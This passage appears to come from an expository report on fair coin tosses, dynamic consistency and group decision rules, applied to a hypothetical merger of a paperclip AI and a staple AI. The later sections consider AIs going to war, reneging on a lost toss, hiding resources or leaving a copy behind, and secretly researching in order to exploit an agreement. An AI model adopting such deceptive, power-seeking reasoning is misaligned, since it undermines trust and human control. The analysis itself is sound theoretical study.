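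Stefánsson and Bradley avoid such prospects by using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which an agent ranks propositions instead of lotteries. A proposition's desirability is how much the agent would welcome learning that it is true. The agent can rank "A won a fair draw" like any other proposition, even though nobody could have guaranteed it in advance. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) extends Jeffrey's theory to what might have happened, so that the value of B's result can depend on whether B could have won. But Jeffrey's axioms are weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so Harsanyi's proof doesn't apply to them as it stands.

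Karni keeps the original axioms by treating a whole procedure as a single outcome. Tossing a fair coin for the kidney is one outcome, and giving it to A is another. A lottery can then select among procedures with any probabilities. For this to work, selecting "give it to A" or "give it to B" with equal odds must differ from selecting the fair toss, although each patient has an even chance in both cases. Karni imagines people choosing among such lotteries behind a "veil of amnesia", knowing that they will later remember the procedure but not how it was selected. Once they have forgotten the lottery, "give it to A" will look like favoritism.

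Karni takes a more familiar case from Mark Machina, in which a mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. She can toss a coin in another room and announce who gets the ticket, or she can toss it in front of them. The odds are the same, but she might well prefer to toss it in front of them. This makes Karni's lotteries possible, but only where people forget about the first draw or never learn of it.

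### Whose utility includes the fairness?

Finer outcomes let a group satisfy independence, but the group may then violate Harsanyi's Pareto condition. The paperclip AI doesn't care whether the staple AI had a chance, and the staple AI doesn't value having had a chance if no staples get made. Both are therefore indifferent between "paperclips, after staples had an even chance" and "paperclips, after staples had none". A successor that values fairness for its own sake prefers the first, which violates Pareto indifference.

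Harsanyi's theorem makes the point general. Neither parent's utility function mentions fairness, so no weighted sum of the two can mention it either.

A fairness term of this kind can also leave both parents worse off. Suppose an official will choose the goal of two AIs' successor. The official already favors one of the AIs, but neither AI knows which, so each thinks it has an even chance. The AIs could hold a public coin toss instead, but that would reduce the chance of success by 1%.

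| | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased official | 0.450 | 0.440 | 0.445 |
| Public coin toss | 0.446 | 0.436 | 0.441 |

Both AIs prefer the official, but a group that adds as little as 0.005 to its total for a fair procedure prefers the toss. Epstein and Segal's group avoids this mistake because it considers only the AIs' expected utilities, but it gives up independence.

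Bradley and Stefánsson consider the objection that people may not care about chances. They reply, in part, that a chance can be good for someone who doesn't want it. A doctor allocating kidneys could reasonably accept that reply. But it won't persuade the paperclip AI, which judges a merger by its own preferences and would be giving up paperclips for nothing it values.

The conflict disappears if the parties themselves care about fair chances. Karni assumes that people who pursue their own interests also have a sense of fairness, which shows in their everyday choices. In the example of two patients, a procedure that gives A a chance p is worth √p to A and √(1 − p) to B. The equally weighted sum peaks at p = ½, where it is about 1.41. A group that takes square roots of expected utilities gets the same number, but here the square roots are part of the patients' own preferences, and the group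 only adds the resulting values.

Karni also describes a choice that could reveal a sense of fairness. Three patients, A, B and C, have equal claims to one kidney, and A is asked to choose between two lotteries:

| | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If A cares only about getting the kidney, A is indifferent between the two lotteries. If A prefers the second because it treats B and C more equally, A cares about fairness apart from self-interest. The test also distinguishes Karni's idea from the diminishing returns of chances, because someone who values only their own chance is indifferent here too, however much an extra chance is worth to them. With only two patients, the two ideas can't be distinguished this way, because A's chance determines B's.

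Karni thinks a group of people with a sense of fairness shouldn't apply Epstein and Segal's quadratic function to their utilities. Each procedure already includes whatever is fair about it, so randomizing again between two procedures adds nothing.

The same approach works for a merger. Suppose the paperclip and staple AIs both dislike lopsided draws, even when the draw favors their own side. If d is the difference between the two goals' chances of being selected, each AI subtracts 0.05 × d² from its utility. The original success rates then give:

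| Procedure | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips for certain | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| Staples for certain | −0.05 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.445 |

A successor with equal weights now prefers tossing a coin to choosing either goal outright. Its favorite draw gives paperclips a 52.5% chance, because paperclips are slightly more likely to succeed. The successor's preferences satisfy independence for lotteries over procedures and never go against a preference that both AIs share.

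But a shared sense of fairness doesn't ensure that both sides will accept the merger. If staples succeed with probability 0.65, the same successor gives paperclips an 81% chance in the draw. The staple AI then has about a 12% chance of reaching its goal, compared with 30% in a war. It will refuse unless it cares much more about fairness than it does here.

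## Why would the loser of the draw accept the result?

A coin toss that everyone wanted beforehand still produces a loser. The best-known story about this comes from the economist Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). As Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) retell it in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, a mother has two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Abby wins the toss. Ben sulks, then argues that his mother should toss again, because she has just shown that she prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat, and she now faces the same choice. His mother replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

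The reply sounds right, but it takes some work to say where Ben's argument fails.

### Ben's argument as a decision tree

The mother's decision has three stages:

1. She gives the treat to Abby, gives it to Ben, or tosses a coin.
2. If she tosses, the coin lands heads and Abby wins, or it lands tails and Ben wins.
3. Having seen the coin, she either hands the treat to the winner or tosses again.

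Ben relies on two assumptions that Bradley and Stefánsson separate. One is consequentialism, which in this debate means only that a choice should depend on what can still happen, not on what might have happened earlier. The other is reduction, which means that a plan is worth as much as the single lottery with the same results at the same probabilities.

By reduction, the plan of tossing once and obeying the coin is equivalent to a 50–50 lottery for the treat, so the mother prefers it to giving the treat to either child outright. By consequentialism, once Abby has won, the mother should choose as if the first toss had never happened, so she prefers another toss to giving Abby the treat. She therefore abandons the plan she judged best at the start, which makes her dynamically inconsistent. The loser of the second toss can use the same argument, and so can the loser of every later toss, so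 the mother never awards the treat.

The economist Peter Hammond used reasoning of this kind to defend the independence axiom, and Gul and Lantto (1990) set out his argument in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*. Suppose an agent prefers P to Q, and will choose between them if a coin lands heads but get R if it lands tails. Consequentialism implies that the agent still picks P on heads. If it is dynamically consistent, "P on heads, R on tails" must have been its best plan from the start. Reduction then implies that it prefers the mixture of P and R to the mixture of Q and R, as the independence axiom requires. So a group that wants Diamond's coin has to give up consequentialism, reduction or dynamic consistency.

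Ben's puzzle gets worse if the two awards aren't equally good. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) point out in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that a decision maker who looks only ahead would then never choose the less favored award after the toss. For example, a successor that maximizes Epstein and Segal's W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂ ranks a fair coin above paperclips, and paperclips above staples. If the coin came up for staples, it would rather make paperclips, and it would like another toss even more.

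### Does a lost chance still count?

Machina answers by giving up consequentialism. Gul and Lantto quote Machina as saying that a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which doesn't make it irrelevant. Someone who has eaten lunch has none left, but is not in the same position as someone who missed it. Ben has likewise used up his chance, rather than never having had one.

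On this view, the mother evaluates each option together with the branch that didn't happen. Suppose she uses W, with the treat worth 1 to each child. If Abby keeps the treat, each child's overall chance is one in two. If the mother tosses again only because Ben lost, Abby's overall chance falls to one in four and Ben's rises to three in four.

| After Abby wins | W, counting only what can still happen | W, counting the first toss too |
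|---|---|---|
| Abby gets the treat | 1 | 1.25 |
| The mother tosses again | 1.25 | 1.19 |

Bradley and Stefánsson give the same answer in terms of fairness, arguing that a second toss would favor Ben by three to one. This assumes that the mother would have let the first result stand if Ben had won. If she would have tossed again either way, each child's overall chance is still one in two, and the second toss is merely pointless. They also mention the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen's simpler explanation that the treat belongs to Abby once she has won it, so Ben no longer has a claim.

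Gul and Lantto think Machina's view needs a limit. They argue that if the best of the original options is still available after a risk has passed, the person has no cause for disappointment or elation and should be willing to choose that option again. Under this weaker rule Ben is right, because a 50–50 toss was the mother's best option at the start and she can still have it. Assuming continuity and a preference for better odds of better prizes, they prove that a consistent decision maker who follows the rule must be indifferent between any two equally good lotteries and every mixture of them. A group that strictly prefers Diamond's coin violates this condition. But Gul and Lantto set the mother's case aside in a footnote, because it seems to depend on fairness with an indivisible prize and may matter less to a theory of rational choice. That is a large exception for this report. The first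 toss matters to the mother because a second one would take something from Abby, whether or not anyone is disappointed.

Giving up reduction instead would also make the mother consistent. Dekel and colleagues study decision makers who work backward through a multi-stage lottery, replacing each later stage with a sure result of the same value. If giving the treat to Abby and giving it to Ben are equally good, a mother who reasons this way values both outcomes of the toss equally, so the toss is worth no more to her than either award. She never breaks her plan, but only because she no longer has a reason to toss a coin before handing over the treat.

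### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen called an agent resolute if it picks the best plan for the whole decision tree and then carries it out without reconsidering. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* uses this idea to answer the objection that anyone who violates independence can be exploited. The exploiter usually charges the agent a fee to switch plans before a coin lands, and another to switch back afterward. A resolute agent turns down the second trade. As the post notes, Hammond's argument for independence depends on consequentialism as well as dynamic consistency, so an agent can stick to its plans and still violate independence.

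A sophisticated agent instead predicts what it will want later and chooses the best plan that it will actually carry out. If the mother can toss at most three times, she foresees that she will use all three tosses and obey the last. The result is fair, but the first two tosses waste time.

A sophisticated agent may also decide not to toss a coin at all. In an example from Bradley and Stefánsson, an official can give a good to Robbie or toss a coin between two other people, but the toss slightly reduces what the winner gets. Say the good is worth 1 to Robbie and 0.99 to the winner. The official may prefer the toss because it spreads the chances. But once the coin has landed, the official can still give the good to Robbie, who would benefit slightly more, and by consequentialism there is no fairness left to gain. A sophisticated official foresees this and gives the good to Robbie at the start.

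Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people use coins fairly all the time. If a chance is worth something in itself, part of the benefit of the toss doesn't depend on how the coin lands. An official who ignores the coin takes that benefit away, even though the choice comes after the toss, because the two people had a real chance only if the official was going to obey the coin. On this view, obeying it is the best choice even after it lands, so the official can be both sophisticated and resolute. Whether this violates consequentialism depends on whether the chances count as part of the outcomes.

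Garrabrant defends the couple with the back-up plan on similar grounds. They planned to move to Atlanta if Bob didn't get the job in California. When he doesn't get it, someone could offer to switch them to Boston for a penny, since they would have preferred Boston if California had never been possible. They refuse because Bob's prospects in the other branches were good enough for him to accept a worse result in this one. Garrabrant calls the couple updateless because they keep following the policy that was best before they learned which branch they were in.

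Garrabrant goes further than resolute choice by applying this to plans nobody made. Suppose the couple never discussed a back-up, and the employer withdraws an offer they had already accepted. Garrabrant thinks they might still move to Atlanta, because they would have chosen it if they had considered the possibility in advance. But the answer depends on when they imagine having the discussion. Before Bob applied, the chance of an offer might have been below one in eight, in which case Boston would have been the better back-up. The parties to an actual agreement at least know when they made it, and so which prospects they took into account.

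### Choices that make everyone's prospects worse

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote the proof about Ann and Bob with Kowalczyk, has argued against ex ante prioritarianism, the view that raising someone's expected utility matters more if it is low to begin with. One way to apply this view is to add up the square roots of people's expected utilities. Gustafsson objects that following this view can lead to a sequence of choices that worsens everyone's expectations.

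For example, suppose a fair coin will decide which of two patients gets a kidney, but after the toss the hospital can still exchange the kidney for a drug that gives each patient a utility of 0.45 for certain.

| What the group maximizes | Before the toss, if the winner will keep the kidney | After the toss, kidney to the winner | After the toss, drug for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
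| Sum of square roots of expected utilities | 1.41 | 1 | 1.34 |
| W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂ | 1.25 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Product of expected utilities | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the group applies any of the last three rules afresh after the toss, it will exchange the kidney for the drug, whoever wins. Each patient therefore expects 0.45 before the toss, instead of the 0.5 they would expect if the group let the winner keep the kidney.

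The objection applies beyond these three formulas to any continuous rule that depends only on expected utilities and ranks the coin strictly above both awards. Such a rule must also rank a guaranteed result just short of 0.5 for each patient above both awards, so the group will make the same kind of exchange. The objection therefore applies to Epstein and Segal's functions and Garrabrant's geometric mean, as well as the square roots.

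This problem doesn't arise for a group that maximizes a sum of the patients' utilities with fixed weights. If such a group chose the drug after both heads and tails, the drug would have to give a higher weighted sum in each case, and so a higher expected sum before the toss. The drug therefore couldn't leave both patients worse off in expectation. This is still true if the patients value fair chances and the group adds up their utilities, as Karni proposed. A group that values equal results, by averaging the square roots of the utilities patients end up with, is also consistent because it prefers the drug both before and after the toss, but it overrides the patients' shared preference from the start.

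A resolute group can keep any of the three rules in the table and avoid the loss, because it compares whole plans and sticks to the one that lets the winner keep the kidney. A sophisticated group can foresee the exchange, but unless it can make the drug unavailable, each patient still expects only 0.45. So the objection is strong against groups that reapply their rule to whatever prospects remain, and it gives a group that wants to use the coin a good reason to be resolute.

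### What people do with a second chance

Unlike Machina's mother, many people in her position don't keep to their plan. Andreoni and colleagues recruited 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego, and asked them to divide lottery tickets between two poor households in Kenya. There were 20 tickets, and the household holding the winning one would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already assigned ten, often very unevenly, and the subject assigned the other ten. If the computer gave eight tickets to household A and two to household B, a subject could equalize the overall chances by giving two to A and eight to B. Most initial choices equalized the chances in this way.

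The 239 subjects in the four main treatments later got a surprise opportunity to revise their choices. They learned that one of their own tickets had won, but not which one. The computer's tickets were now worthless, and household B, with eight of the subject's ten tickets, had an 80% chance. Many subjects then gave each household five tickets. A policy of doing so gives A an overall chance of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.5 = 65%, even though the equal split looks fair at that moment.

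In 44% of cases, subjects first equalized the overall chances and then switched to an even split of their own tickets. They equalized the overall chances and kept them that way in only 17% of cases. Of the 71 subjects who until then had made choices only before the draw, 79% revised at least one choice. Switching was still the most common pattern among subjects who had already made choices both before and after news of the draw.

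The subjects preferred some options to others and weren't just choosing at random. In another treatment, Andreoni and colleagues offered to raise the prize if subjects moved all their tickets to the household they had favored less. Even when the offer raised the prize from $10 to $15, subjects refused 47% of the time. In a survey about their decisions, almost all those who had switched said they wanted equal chances on both occasions, and nobody mentioned a conflict between the two.

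If these people saw their revisions as lapses, they should have wanted to prevent them. Andreoni and colleagues tested this with 72 subjects, who went through four rounds with surprise revisions and then four in which they could give up the right to revise. The subjects chose to commit 41% of the time and to stay flexible 30%, and otherwise said they didn't care. The share of choices they revised fell from 65% to 37%.

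That looks like a demand for self-control until one asks who committed. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) break the choices down in the working-paper version of *When Fair Isn't Fair*:

| Behavior in the first four rounds | Chose to commit | Chose to stay flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Never revised | More than 65% | 12% |
| Revised twice, each time from equal overall chances to an even split | 17% | More than 50% |

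The people most likely to commit had nothing to guard against, and may just have wanted to avoid entering their choices twice. Those who chose flexibility revised 85% of their choices. Another 46 subjects had to write instructions in advance in case one of their own tickets won. Of these instructions, 57% specified an even split and only 16% kept the overall chances equal.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for the simple rule of equalizing whatever chances are still open when one acts. A mother who followed this rule would toss again for Ben. The experiment differs importantly from her case because no household had won anything when the subjects made their revisions. The subjects also had nothing at stake, and household B couldn't complain about losing its advantage. Even so, it would be risky to assume that an impartial judge who cares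 about fair chances will leave a draw alone once part of the result is known.

### The incentive to renege

Ben has to persuade his mother because she has the treat, but the staple AI still has its own resources and can refuse to hand them over without persuading anyone. Ngo raised this problem about Alice and Bob's coin, saying that the loser will have a strong incentive to renege. With the original numbers, a staple AI that loses the toss has no chance of reaching its goal if it keeps the deal and a 0.30 chance if it goes to war.

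Dynamic consistency does not stop the loser from reneging. From the start, the staple AI's favorite plan is to accept the paperclip AI's resources if it wins the toss and fight if it loses. A consistent agent will carry out that plan. The paperclip AI has the same incentive.

| Who has to honor the result | Paperclip AI | Staple AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Only the paperclip AI | 0.20 | 0.59 |
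| Neither AI | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If only the paperclip AI has to honor the result, it faces a war if it wins and gets nothing if it loses, so it will refuse the toss. If neither agent has to honor the result, the two will go to war however the coin lands.

Two resolute AIs could rely on each other's promises if each could tell that the other was resolute. But an AI that intends to cheat has a strong incentive to imitate one that doesn't. Dekel and colleagues also show that Machina's approach can conflict with backward induction, the standard method of predicting a game by reasoning backward from its last move. Backward induction predicts that the loser will fight, so an AI that uses it won't trust a promise to surrender.

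If the draw is repeated, the loser has a reason to accept the result. Suppose two agents toss a coin each day for the use of a computer, which is worth 1 unit a day, and each would expect 0.4 units a day if they fought over it instead. An agent that loses today's toss gains 0.4 by reneging today, but loses 0.1 on every later day, because it then expects 0.4 from fighting instead of 0.5 from the toss. It should therefore accept the loss if it expects the arrangement to last more than four further days. The paperclip and staple AIs have only one universe to toss for, so they need another solution.

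### Building the successor together

Dai suggested Tim Freeman's joint construction to Ngo as a way for an AI to prove what code it runs. It can also take away the opportunity to renege on a merger, because both AIs watch the construction of a single successor and hand everything over to it.

The order of the steps matters. If the AIs toss first and hand over their resources later, the loser learns the result while it can still fight. When the paperclip example came up again in a discussion of Garrabrant's work, a commenter suggested a safer order: both AIs give up their power, then toss a coin they both trust, and only then build the new AI. In more detail, they could proceed as follows:

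1. Agree on the odds, the random device and which result favors which goal.
2. Build the successor together, leaving its goal blank.
3. Transfer all resources to a system that neither AI controls.
4. Toss the coin, install the winning goal and release the resources to the successor.

The system that holds the resources during the toss must have no stake in the result. If it already had a goal that depended on the coin, it might try to influence how the coin landed.

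Once the successor has the paperclip AI's goal, it has no reason to toss again, because making paperclips gives it an expected utility of 0.90 and another fair toss would give it 0.45. Ben's argument doesn't apply to it because it is an ordinary expected-utility agent that never preferred the coin. By contrast, a successor that maximizes W would prefer to toss again unless its designers also made it resolute.

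Joint construction works only if both sides can check what they are building, so Ngo's worry about neural networks that nobody can interpret applies here too. Joint construction also doesn't reveal whether an AI has hidden resources elsewhere or left behind a copy of itself to continue the fight.

### When to toss

Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone who uses a coin to be fair has a reason to avoid learning the result too early. If the mother already knows the coin landed heads, she can't fairly decide whether heads means Abby or Ben. Merging AIs have a more selfish reason to agree on what heads means before they learn the result, since neither will agree to a toss it knows it has lost.

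News about the goals themselves can do similar damage. Suppose research will soon show that one goal has a 0.90 chance of success and the other 0.70, and the AIs think each goal is equally likely to be the easier one. In a war, each AI has a 0.45 chance of winning, and the winner then has the same chance of achieving its goal as the successor would. The table gives each AI's chance of reaching its goal, as estimated before the research.

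| Plan | Each AI's chance |
|---|---|
| Merge before the research, with equal weights | 0.45 |
| Merge before or after the research, and let a fair coin choose the goal | 0.40 |
| Wait for the research, then propose equal weights | 0.36 |

Before the research, like Alice and Bob before the harvest, both AIs gladly accept a successor that will pursue whichever goal turns out to be easier. If they wait for the results and these favor paperclips, the staple AI knows that the successor would ignore staples, so it chooses war, where its chance is 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315, and both AIs lose the better merger.

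Both AIs still do better with a fair coin toss than with a war after the research shows that the paperclip goal has a 0.90 chance of success and the staple goal 0.70. The toss gives the paperclip AI a 0.45 chance of achieving its goal and the staple AI 0.35, compared with 0.405 and 0.315 in a war. Each AI needs at least a 45% chance of winning the draw both before and after the research, because a goal's difficulty lowers the chance of success by the same proportion after a draw or a war. This would change if the research also showed who was likely to win the war.

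The AIs should therefore merge with equal weights before the research if they can, and flip a coin if they can't. But if one AI has secretly done the research and knows its own goal is easier, it will be eager to accept equal weights, which will leave the other with nothing. If the staple AI suspects this, it can insist on a fair coin. That lowers its chance from 0.45 to 0.40 if the suspicion is wrong, and raises it from 0 to 0.35 if the suspicion is right.
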